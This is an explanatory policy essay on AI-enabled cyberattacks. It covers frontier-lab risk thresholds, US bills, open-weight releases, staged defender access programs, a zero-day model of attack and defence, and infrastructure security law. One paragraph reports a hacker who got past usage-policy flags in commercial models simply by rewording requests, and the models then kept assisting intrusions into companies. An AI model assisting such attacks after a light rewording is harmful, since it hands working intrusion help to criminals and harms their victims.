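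Anthropic's wording covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks." Its examples include finding chains of new zero-day exploits, writing complex malware and running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Jackson and colleagues do not list a risk level for it.

| Company and level | What would meet it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations | Capability, with some uplift in the word "existing" |
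| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits or novel attacks on hardened targets without human help | Capability |
| Anthropic | Greatly enhancing or automating destructive attacks | Capability, with some uplift in the word "enhance" |
| Google, Critical | Enough uplift to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | Uplift and expected harm |
| Amazon, Critical | Helping a moderately skilled person beyond what public tools allow | Uplift |
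| Microsoft, High | Helping people of low to medium skill carry out highly destructive attacks | Uplift |

The same model can meet the threshold under one of these wordings but not the other. Suppose a rival publishes an open model that can build zero-day exploits for hardened systems. A second model with the same ability would still meet OpenAI's Critical level, but it would no longer meet Amazon's because it offers nothing beyond what the public already has. Someone worried about total risk will prefer OpenAI's wording, while someone who cares about the effect of the second release will prefer Amazon's.

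Companies use these levels to decide on extra safeguards and limits on deployment, so crossing one doesn't automatically bar a release. With a closed model, monitoring and vetting users may be enough. Those measures stop working when the weights are public, so a level that calls for more safeguards on a closed model may be a reason not to publish an open one. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can fully release a green model, must stage or restrict access to a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one.

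Jackson and colleagues criticize thresholds based on capability alone because they are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. They want thresholds based on numerical estimates of risk that include uncertainty, and they propose using Bayesian networks to produce them. Such a network links uncertain quantities by the probability of each given the others, and analysts update it as new evidence arrives. For example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a model can automate some attack, a 50 percent chance that criminals then use it, and a 10 percent chance that an attack gets past the target's defenses. The chance of all three is 4 percent, and multiplying that by the size of the loss gives the expected harm. If better defenses halve the chance that an attack gets past them, the overall chance falls to 2 percent, even though the model is just as capable.

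This comes closer than a capability test to what supporters of thresholds say they care about, but it is much harder to do. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate it on phishing, where attacks are common, and do not propose a definitive threshold. Destructive attacks on power grids would provide far fewer cases to learn from, so the answer would depend heavily on expert guesses.

### What Congress could let the government block

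As of December 4, 2026, none of the three serious federal bills on frontier AI had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | What the government could block | Measure it implies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Expected harm from one model, weighed against its benefits | July version sent to committee, revised since |
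| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without prior approval | Capability, at least for deciding who must apply | Introduced on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The model's own level of danger, against government standards | Discussion draft |

The scope of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depends heavily on its definitions. The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve the model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or helping with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available."

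A limit on the damage from any single incident does not limit total risk. If a model helped a thousand criminals cause $10 million of damage each, the total would be $10 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit.

The baseline is also unclear. The definition excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A rival's chatbot would not count as such a source, which suggests that the baseline is a world without modern AI. But the separate phrase about help that is "not publicly available" has no such limit, so a developer might argue that anything a rival's open model can do is already public. A court or regulator would have to decide whether the release of GLM-5.3 in effect exempted later models of equal strength.

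Under the July text, publishing weights is an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days or a final one lasting 90, renewable on a fresh finding. An order could halt the danger from a closed service, but for open weights it is useful only before publication, because people could keep using copies they had already downloaded. Acting that early is harder because the risk must be *imminent*, and the danger from a new open model may take months to appear.

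The legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed six sponsors for the original bill, including the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill's last listed action was referral to committee. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would better address the irreversibility of open releases. It would require developers to get the regulator's approval before release, while the weights are still private. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In June the president signed an order asking companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before full release. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary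 Review of Top AI Models* reports that the reviewers assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities." By October this had become a de facto licensing system, but the administration had not published its rules, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that even the list of covered models was unclear.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors also want emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Neither standard depends on whether a rival has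 already released something similar. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. This provision comes closest of any in the three bills to controlling total risk, because it addresses capability growth and not just one release. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

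### If a foreign developer releases an equal model

Restricting releases would do little if attackers could download an equally good model from another country. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and, like the Stimson Center, wants governments to concentrate on security instead. He points to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open model that came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation found it competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That weakness is less reassuring since the release of GLM-5.3.

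Uren also describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine, and the hacker got past each by rewording his request. Keeping the weights private therefore didn't stop a careless attacker from using the capability. This weakens the case for restriction but doesn't remove it, because a developer that discovers such a customer can close the account and improve its safeguards, which it couldn't do if the attacker were running published weights.

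In the option-value example, if a rival has a probability r of immediately releasing an equal model, the expected gain from waiting is (1 − r) × $64 million, which falls to zero when the rival's release is certain. If the country also loses $20 million whenever a foreign model takes its developer's place, waiting is still worthwhile as long as r is below about 76 percent. The objection is therefore decisive only when an equal foreign release is nearly certain and immediate, and it is much weaker when such a release is merely possible.

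Some supporters of restriction reply that governments can make such a release less likely by limiting computing power. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and Tse and colleagues note that retraining and running the largest open models also takes substantial computing power and expertise. Limits could therefore slow both a foreign developer and the people who misuse its model. But some chips get past the limits, and in December 2026 members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of its chips to China. Better algorithms also let developers do more with less computing power. The July FRONTIER text handles this badly because it lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model that needed only half that much computing would fall outside the law.

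Another reply is that countries and companies can coordinate. Z.ai took part in a framework that calls for suspending dangerous releases, and it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Both suggest that American companies aren't the only ones willing to discuss limits. This evidence is modest, since the framework is voluntary and Z.ai eventually published the weights. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to open. A common threshold would need some way to check that developers were applying it.

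The most practical reply is that a restriction that held for half a year would postpone some attacks and give defenders time to fix flaws first. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months, somewhat longer than the lag AISI measured for cyber capabilities. But these figures compare open models with the best closed ones, so they don't measure the delay from restricting a weaker model. An American ban on open models no better than GLM-5.3 would not delay attackers, because they can already download GLM-5.3. A restriction causes a delay only if the withheld model is more capable than every open model available elsewhere, and the value of that delay depends on how much defenders get done before other open models catch up.

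## The case for giving defenders a head start

Supporters of a head start would give vetted defenders the most capable models months before everyone else, so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. They accept that attackers will eventually get similar models, but are optimistic about the long-run equilibrium, the state reached once both sides have fully adopted the technology. Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage then, after a possibly tumultuous transition. *Mythos and the Shrinking Patch Window* calls Glasswing an attempt to gain time and suggests Anthropic's prediction may come true mainly for organizations with the most resources.

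### Defensive acceleration

The broader idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. He published *My techno-optimism* (2023) a month after the investor Marc Andreessen called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but wanted people to speed up some technologies more than others. He favored technologies that protect people over those that help to harm them, and those that spread power over those that concentrate it. He called this d/acc, where the d stands for "decentralized," "democratic," "differential" and "defensive." He applied it to cybersecurity, physical defense, biological defense and defense against misinformation.

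In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin explains what goes wrong when people drop part of the idea. If they spread technology without favoring defense, attacks stay easy, and the world faces either a constant risk of catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently. If they favor defense but leave it to a central authority, they have to trust that authority, which he thinks is often the source of the risk. If they try to slow all technology down, they give up large benefits, and whoever quietly cheats gets ahead.

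The objection Buterin found most compelling came from critics in AI safety, who told him that superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, so building defenses would not be enough and governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology. His first answer was legal liability, which might extend to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. If that proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He thinks one year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. By that reasoning, how hard defenders work during a head start matters far more than how long it lasts.

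### Staged access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In cybersecurity, the main form of defensive acceleration is staged access, which means giving a capable model to vetted defenders before the public. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos when it launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic engineers with no security training had found that they could ask the model for a serious vulnerability in the evening and have a complete working exploit by morning. A public release would have let anyone do the same.

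Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June, Davison reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Anthropic later added 150 more organizations. In October it merged Glasswing with another access program to create three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

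OpenAI built a larger program, Daybreak, on the same principle. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive work. By September 2026, 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also committed $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, aimed first at defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. It wanted them to use the subsidized access within six months.

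OpenAI still gave far fewer people access to its newest model. In November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes, and offered the model first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026).

These programs favor defense, but they are not decentralized in Buterin's sense, because a company decides who counts as a defender. The July break-in at Hugging Face somewhat supports his worry about centralization, because it began with OpenAI's tests of models with reduced safeguards. Withholding a model from the public doesn't protect outsiders from the developer's mistakes.

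### Two meanings of the "defender's window"

OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window." In August 2026, more than 150 organizations joined it in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that the time to strengthen defenses was limited. OpenAI's October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, defines the window as a brief period in which AI can give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage." The blueprint asks governments to require that AI developers, companies that host models, and users each secure the systems they control. It also calls for better-equipped public institutions and more investment in fixing old problems such as insecure software and weak access controls.

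OpenAI's announcement of the blueprint defines the window as the time left before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. By this definition, the window's length doesn't depend on how well defenders use it.

OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to finding and fixing flaws continuously with AI agents, uses the term "window" differently, to mean the gap between the capability that is widely available and the defensive capability that organizations have put to use. In the guide's diagram, defensive capability stays flat until an organization adopts continuous defense, then rises steeply toward the level of the best models. An organization that never adopts continuous defense will have no window, even if it had access to the best model first. OpenAI says the curves are illustrations, not measurements or forecasts, so they can't show how many months defenders have.

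The number of organizations approved for Daybreak measures access but not protection, which is harder to measure and takes far more work to achieve. OpenAI put more than 250 people on its own recent security sprint and treated it as urgently as a live incident. Even then, it cautions that a finding its staff marked as complete did not necessarily have an independently verified fix in place.

The guide names two advantages for defenders. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones. The first advantage can last indefinitely if the code is private, but the second lasts only while developers hold back their newest models and open models remain behind.

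### Why more searching helps attackers first

The most explicit theory behind the long-run forecast is Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days. Its full formula adds a limit to the simpler version given earlier, because neither side can find more flaws than exist:

E[S] = min{N, A} × (N − min{N, D}) / N

Here min{N, A} means the smaller of N and A. Now suppose that both sides make the same effort and each finds a share p of the flaws, so that A = D = pN. The formula becomes

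E[S] = pN × (N − pN) / N = N·p·(1 − p)

Attackers can use a flaw if they have found it, with probability p, and defenders have missed it, with probability 1 − p. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this. It assumes 100 flaws, two equally skilled sides that search independently, and defenders who fix everything they find.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Flaws attackers find | Share defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
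|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% | about 1 |

When p is low, the two sides rarely find the same flaws. At p = 0.1, defenders fix only one of the ten flaws that attackers have found. If both sides then search harder, attackers gain many new flaws and lose few. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that a flaw found by a defender is unlikely to have also been found by an attacker, which would make defensive searching nearly useless. His argument holds in the model at low levels of effort. Above p = 0.5, attackers are running out of flaws to find, and defenders fix the flaws attackers already have faster than attackers find new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive scaling.

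The ratio-for-success follows the same path. Suppose there are 10 flaws and an attacker wants one zero-day. If the defender invests 1 unit, the attacker needs about 1.1 units, so the ratio is 0.9. If the defender invests 5 units, the attacker needs only 2, and the ratio rises to 2.5. If the defender invests 9 units, the attacker needs all 10, and the ratio falls back to 0.9. If the defender invests more than 9, the attacker's expected number of zero-days stays below one, however much the attacker invests.

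Garfinkel and Dafoe compare fixing software flaws to building a wall along a border. An invader can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so a complete wall is worth much more than twice as much. Similarly, a defender who fixes half the flaws in a program still leaves plenty for an attacker to use, so most of the benefit comes from fixing the rest.

Other contests don't shift toward defense this way. In a simple model of missile defense, every interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides fire ten times as many missiles, about ten times as many get through. Attackers keep gaining unless the defender can saturate the airspace with interceptors. Some AI-enabled attacks may be more like missile attacks than searches for software flaws. Phishing, for example, doesn't use up a fixed list of weaknesses, and each message has some chance of fooling someone. Garfinkel and Dafoe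 left such attacks for later work. Their result is a reason for optimism about software flaws, but it shouldn't be generalized to all of cybersecurity.

Even for software flaws, they call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. Suppose p is 0.5, so each side finds 50 of a program's 100 flaws. If defenders have found 40 of the 50 that attackers found, attackers have 10 usable flaws, compared with 25 if the two sides had searched independently. It is also hard to place a real program on the curve, because nobody knows N, its total number of flaws. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox could be most of those in the browser or a small fraction.

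### What the long-run result needs

In the model, improvement eventually favors defenders only if the stock of flaws is limited. If there are a million flaws and each side finds 1,000, attackers can use 999 of the ones they find. If both sides become ten times better, attackers can use 9,900, and defenders are still far from the point where further improvement starts to favor them. Programmers also keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find most of the existing ones faster than new ones appear.

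In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman gives two reasons to think AI could shrink the stock of software vulnerabilities. The first is that OpenAI has begun training models specifically to write more secure code than humans do. The second is that models are good at mathematical proof, which engineers can use to verify that software has the security properties they want. Writing such proofs by hand has been too laborious for most software.

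The entrepreneur Steve Blank is more doubtful in *Anthropic Mythos*. He argues that a one-time defensive push will fail because attack tools will keep improving exponentially and there is "no stable equilibrium to return to." Defenders would have to increase their investment as fast as attackers improve, though he hopes AI-driven defensive tools will eventually create a new equilibrium. The disagreement is partly about whether N, the stock of weaknesses, grows as models improve. If better models only find more of the same weaknesses, those will eventually run out. But if each generation can exploit kinds of weakness that earlier ones couldn't, defenders may never catch up.

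Fixes also have to reach users. Suppose a typical system receives only a share f of the fixes that defenders produce. The number of flaws attackers can use on that system is then

N·p·(1 − f·p)

With 100 flaws and half of the fixes installed, attackers have 9.5 usable flaws at p = 0.1, 37.5 at p = 0.5 and 49.5 at p = 0.9, and the number never falls as p rises. In this model, the defensive phase occurs only on systems that receive more than half of the fixes.

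Anthropic's Glasswing has found security flaws much faster than they have been fixed. As of November 2, Anthropic reported 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger entries. As Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 5,276 were distinct and still considered valid. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these to the software's maintainers without a recorded fix and was still preparing to report 193. Only 217 were marked as fixed. Garrity adds in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the total had grown by almost 12,000 findings since September 8, while the ledger had gained 15 fixes.

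The figure of 217 understates what the project achieved. Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally, and Garrity himself has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to the company. One Firefox release contained more fixes than the entire ledger. But the delay is real, and Anthropic has said its capacity to check findings by hand is a bottleneck. In October it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000.

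Anthropic responded with a scanner that open-source maintainers can run themselves, which moves much of the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine were still undecided. In the model, defenders benefit only from the flaws they fix, so a long list of unverified reports does not reduce the flaws attackers can use.

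The two sides must also have comparable skill. If attackers find each of N flaws with probability a and defenders fix it with probability d, attackers can use N·a·(1 − d) flaws. With 100 flaws, a = 0.9 and d = 0.5, that is 45. With a = 0.5 and d = 0.9, it is 5. Staged access is meant to produce the second case. In live networks, though, equal access to a model may not mean equal skill, because defenders, in the NCSC's view, can't use AI in the way attackers can.

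Brockman offers his personal website as an example of what a defender can do. ChatGPT found 13 issues there in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, including some he wouldn't have known how to fix. This is encouraging for small organizations without security staff, although a simple personal site is much easier to change safely than a hospital network. The example is weak evidence for staged access because he used a model that was already public.

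### Three claims about a head start

Arguments for a head start often merge three claims: that defenders win in the long run, that a head start shortens the transition, and that it lowers total harm along the way. An extension of the illustration shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and a side with the newest model can find 10 of them in the first year, 50 in the second, 90 in the third and 99 from then on. A side without that model is one year behind. Defenders fix every flaw they find, and each usable flaw does the same amount of damage per year. The table gives the number of flaws attackers can use each year, and the total represents harm over the whole period.

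| Who has the newest model | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 9 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| Defenders only | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Neither side | 9 | 9 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 53 |
| Attackers only | 9 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 1 | 110 |

Defenders win in the long run in every row because attackers end up with about one usable flaw. Since the long-run outcome is the same in every row, it is not evidence for or against giving defenders a head start.

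If only defenders have the newest model, total harm is less than half of what it would be if both sides had it. But attackers are down to one usable flaw in year 4 either way, so the head start lowers harm without shortening the transition. To shorten it, a program would have to make defenders improve faster than they would after a public release, which early access alone doesn't do. OpenAI's subsidies and training might do that, and so might a deadline.

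The last row describes a defender that runs a year behind while attackers do not. This could happen to an organization left out of a staged-access program if attackers got an equally good model elsewhere. Compared with a public release that both sides used promptly, its total harm rises from 45 to 110, and the transition takes a year longer. For this organization, defenders still win in the long run, but the head start given to others has neither shortened the transition nor lowered harm. (If attackers got an open-weight model, the organization could download it too, so the worst case applies mainly to defenders who can't use such a model or are slow to do so.)

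A program's effect therefore depends on whether it delays attackers and on how many defenders it covers. If it delays attackers, harm to each vetted defender falls from 45 to 21, while harm to each excluded defender rises from 45 to 53, because both the worst year and the good outcome come later. If all defenders count equally, the program lowers total harm when it covers more than about a quarter of them. If the program doesn't delay attackers, vetted defenders do no better than after a public release, and excluded defenders may do much worse.

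This calculation understates the benefit of programs that admit software makers. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organizations that never had access to Mythos. Fifty well-chosen partners could protect a large share of the world's computers. The calculation is a better guide to work that each organization must do itself, such as correcting its own network settings.

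Saxe thinks restricting access is the wrong approach because the outcome depends on who adopts AI, how they adopt it and how fast. He notes that AI tools for deceiving people had been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. If attackers are slow to adopt new tools even when they can get them, a formal head start helps defenders less, and the harm from excluding some defenders matters more. But phishing worked well before AI, so attackers may have had little reason to change. They could adopt a model faster if it let them do something they couldn't do before.

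Data on actual attacks provide only a limited test of these claims. Garrity found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 vulnerabilities he traced to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the flaws in time, or attackers may never have had much use for them. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

The lead also has to be renewed. If the lag AISI measured between closed and open models applies to Mythos Preview, the lead that Glasswing's partners gained in April would have run out between August and November. Developers can renew it by giving each new model to defenders first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. But the new model will find more flaws, and many maintainers have yet to deal with the reports from the last one. Garrity warned in September that other people would rediscover flaws left unfixed. By November, the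 number of ledger entries marked as duplicates had risen from 2 to 1,670. If other researchers can find the same flaws within months, attackers probably can too.

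## The case for regulating critical infrastructure

Supporters of security rules for power, water, health care, finance and telecoms worry mainly about rare, very large losses. They think operators spend too little on preventing these losses because most of the harm falls on other people. Early access to a capable AI model doesn't solve this problem, because an operator could use the best model available to identify fixes and still have no financial reason to pay for them.

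### What a hospital loses and what everyone loses

Suppose a hospital has a 5 percent chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts it down for two weeks. The hospital would lose $20 million in revenue and repair costs. Its patients, the hospitals that take them in and the local economy would lose another $180 million. For $2 million a year, the hospital could separate its networks and keep tested backups, which would lower the chance of a shutdown to 2 percent.

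| Whose losses count | Loss per shutdown | Expected yearly saving | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's only | $20 million | $0.6 million | $2 million | −$1.4 million |
| Everyone's | $200 million | $6 million | $2 million | $4 million |

A hospital that considers only its own finances will turn this investment down. The $180 million is an external cost, meaning harm that an operator's failure causes but the operator doesn't pay for. A government could use subsidies, liability or a legal duty to get the hospital to invest. Liability works badly for the largest losses, because a hospital with $50 million in assets cannot pay $180 million in damages.

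The numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that external costs are large. Healey cites a RAND study in which a one-day attack on a systemically important company could cost its suppliers and customers many times what it would cost the company.

In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model how much firms underinvest in security when a break-in at one firm can spread to others. Each firm counts its own losses, including harm that spreads outward and comes back to it, but ignores the harm it passes on to other firms. Suppose each unit of risk at a software supplier adds half a unit at each of its four customers, and nothing comes back. The supplier counts 1 unit of harm, while the total is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Prevention in the model is proportional to the harm counted, so the supplier buys a third of the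 prevention that would be best for all five firms together.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 200 firms, which uses illustrative numbers, requiring each firm to reach the best level of prevention cut expected harm by 39 percent. They also argue that voluntary coordination would not help, since each firm's cheapest choice is the same whatever the others do. That conclusion depends on how they set up the model. If a hospital's security spending pays off only when its software supplier is also secure, an agreement between the two could be enough. Their total also leaves out harm to anyone other than the firms in the network, such as patients, so it understates the harm to others in a hospital's case.

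### Measuring the tail

External costs can justify regulation even when losses are small and frequent. The focus on extreme losses needs its own measures. Let L be a sector's total loss from cyberattacks in a year and x a threshold, such as $1 billion. Two quantities describe the tail:

P(L > x), the probability of a loss above the threshold

E[L | L > x], the average loss given that the threshold is passed

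Multiplying the yearly probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause gives the part of the expected yearly loss that comes from disasters. Either factor can also change without the other. Better protection of a power grid might make a disaster less likely, while spare transformers would reduce the loss if one happened.

In the next example, the retail sector loses $100 million every year. The power sector loses $50 million in 99 years out of 100 and $5.05 billion in the other.

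| | Retail | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a typical year | $100 million | $50 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Probability of a loss above $1 billion | 0 | 1 percent |
| Average loss when it is above $1 billion | Not applicable | $5.05 billion |
| Average loss in the worst 5 percent of years | $100 million | $1.05 billion |

The last row is the expected shortfall, which Nagaraj and Lee use. It averages losses over a fixed share of the worst years instead of using a dollar threshold. For the power sector, the worst 5 percent of years are the disaster year and four ordinary ones, so the average is (5,050 + 4 × 50) / 5 = $1,050 million.

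Someone who cares only about expected loss would treat one loss of $5 billion the same as fifty losses of $100 million, so supporters of infrastructure rules have to explain why the single loss is worse. Their best reason is that people cope with small failures by using whatever still works. If one hospital closes, ambulances can go to the next one, but if every hospital in a region closes, people die of conditions that are normally treatable. If the dollar figures already include those deaths, though, giving extra weight to the largest losses is a judgment about how much risk a society should accept.

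### When many systems fail together

Correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share software, a supplier or a weakness, can make extreme losses much more likely without changing the average. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of shutting down in a given year. The expected number of shutdowns is 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten hospitals shut down in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. If the only cause of shutdowns is a failure at a shared records supplier that takes down all ten at once, the expected number is still 0.1, but the chance of losing all ten is one in 100.

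Adding more hospitals doesn't reduce this risk. Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected shortfall, or average loss in the worst 5 percent of years, for a shock that hits every institution at once. If such a shock has a 3 percent chance of happening each year, the expected shortfall is 60 percent of the shock's full loss, whether ten institutions share the supplier or ten thousand. They also cite a study of the US wholesale payment system in which an attack on the five most active banks would affect about a third of the network by value.

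The SolarWinds intrusion exposed 18,000 organizations through one supplier. The Russian attackers actively broke into 110 of them, or about 0.6 percent. That low share is only partly reassuring, because the attackers were spying and had reasons to be selective. Healey warns that states' intentions can change quickly and expects some to use such access to disrupt and destroy. SolarWinds is good evidence that one supplier's failure can expose thousands of organizations together, but it doesn't show how many would have stopped working if the attackers had wanted that.

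An attacker may also choose a supplier because so many organizations depend on it. Nagaraj and Lee derive the number of customers at which this becomes worthwhile. Suppose an attack on one ordinary firm costs the attacker $1 million and brings in $2 million. Breaking into the shared supplier costs $10 million, plus an expected $9 million from the greater risk of punishment, and brings in $500,000 per customer. The supplier becomes the better target once it has more than 40 customers. If a regulator makes it secure enough that breaking in costs $20 million, the threshold rises to 60. The higher cost would do less to deter a state that wants disruption and hardly cares about the expense.

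Dividing a network into isolated parts limits the damage after a break-in. In one simulation, an attack that starts in one place reaches 80 percent of a connected network, but only 10 percent of a network with eight isolated parts. An attacker who gets into all eight parts still reaches 80 percent. The parts therefore need separate credentials and suppliers. A hospital group that buys one records system for all its sites doesn't have that separation.

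### What the laws measure

Five laws show how lawmakers have turned these concerns into rules. None of them sets a numerical limit on the probability of a disaster.

| Law | Who has duties | Loss or event it refers to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Operators in 18 critical sectors | Incidents, by likelihood and severity, including harm to society | In force, with national laws incomplete in some countries |
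| DORA (EU) | Financial firms and their critical technology suppliers | Disruption of financial services | Applied since January 2025 |
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure operators | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | Reporting duties await a final rule |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier AI developers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | In force since January 2026 |
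| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier AI developers | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, known as NIS2, addresses external costs most directly. Article 21, reproduced in Eduverse's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*, requires operators to limit the impact of incidents "on recipients of their services and on other services." A hospital therefore can't decide how much security is enough by looking only at its own losses. The measures must be proportionate to the likelihood and severity of incidents, "including their societal and economic impact," according to Prighter's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*. Taken literally, this standard is closer to expected social loss than to either measure of the tail. But the directive also requires backups, disaster recovery and supply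 chain security, which can all reduce extreme losses.

EU countries have to write the NIS2 directive into national law, and some are late. *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported Ireland's referral in July. France, Spain and the Netherlands also face court cases, according to *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay* (Kitson, 2026). Nearly two years after the deadline, Ireland could have to pay €2.8 million plus daily fines (The Irish Times, *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines*, 2026).

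The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with correlated failure more directly. EU supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it themselves. When deciding, they consider how the supplier's large-scale failure would affect financial services. This resembles asking for the average loss given a disaster, though supervisors don't have to put a number on it. Nagaraj and Lee favor this kind of supervision because it can make a shared supplier a less attractive target, both by making it harder to break into and by raising attackers' risk of punishment.

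Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks raised concern about voluntary reporting (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Operators will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

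CIRCIA could help others measure the tail of rare, severe attacks, though it doesn't measure it directly. CISA says that better reports let it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated, which is how someone would notice a weakness shared by fifty water utilities. Reporting has the same incentive problem as security spending, because the victim does the work and risks embarrassment while most of the benefit goes to organizations that haven't been attacked yet.

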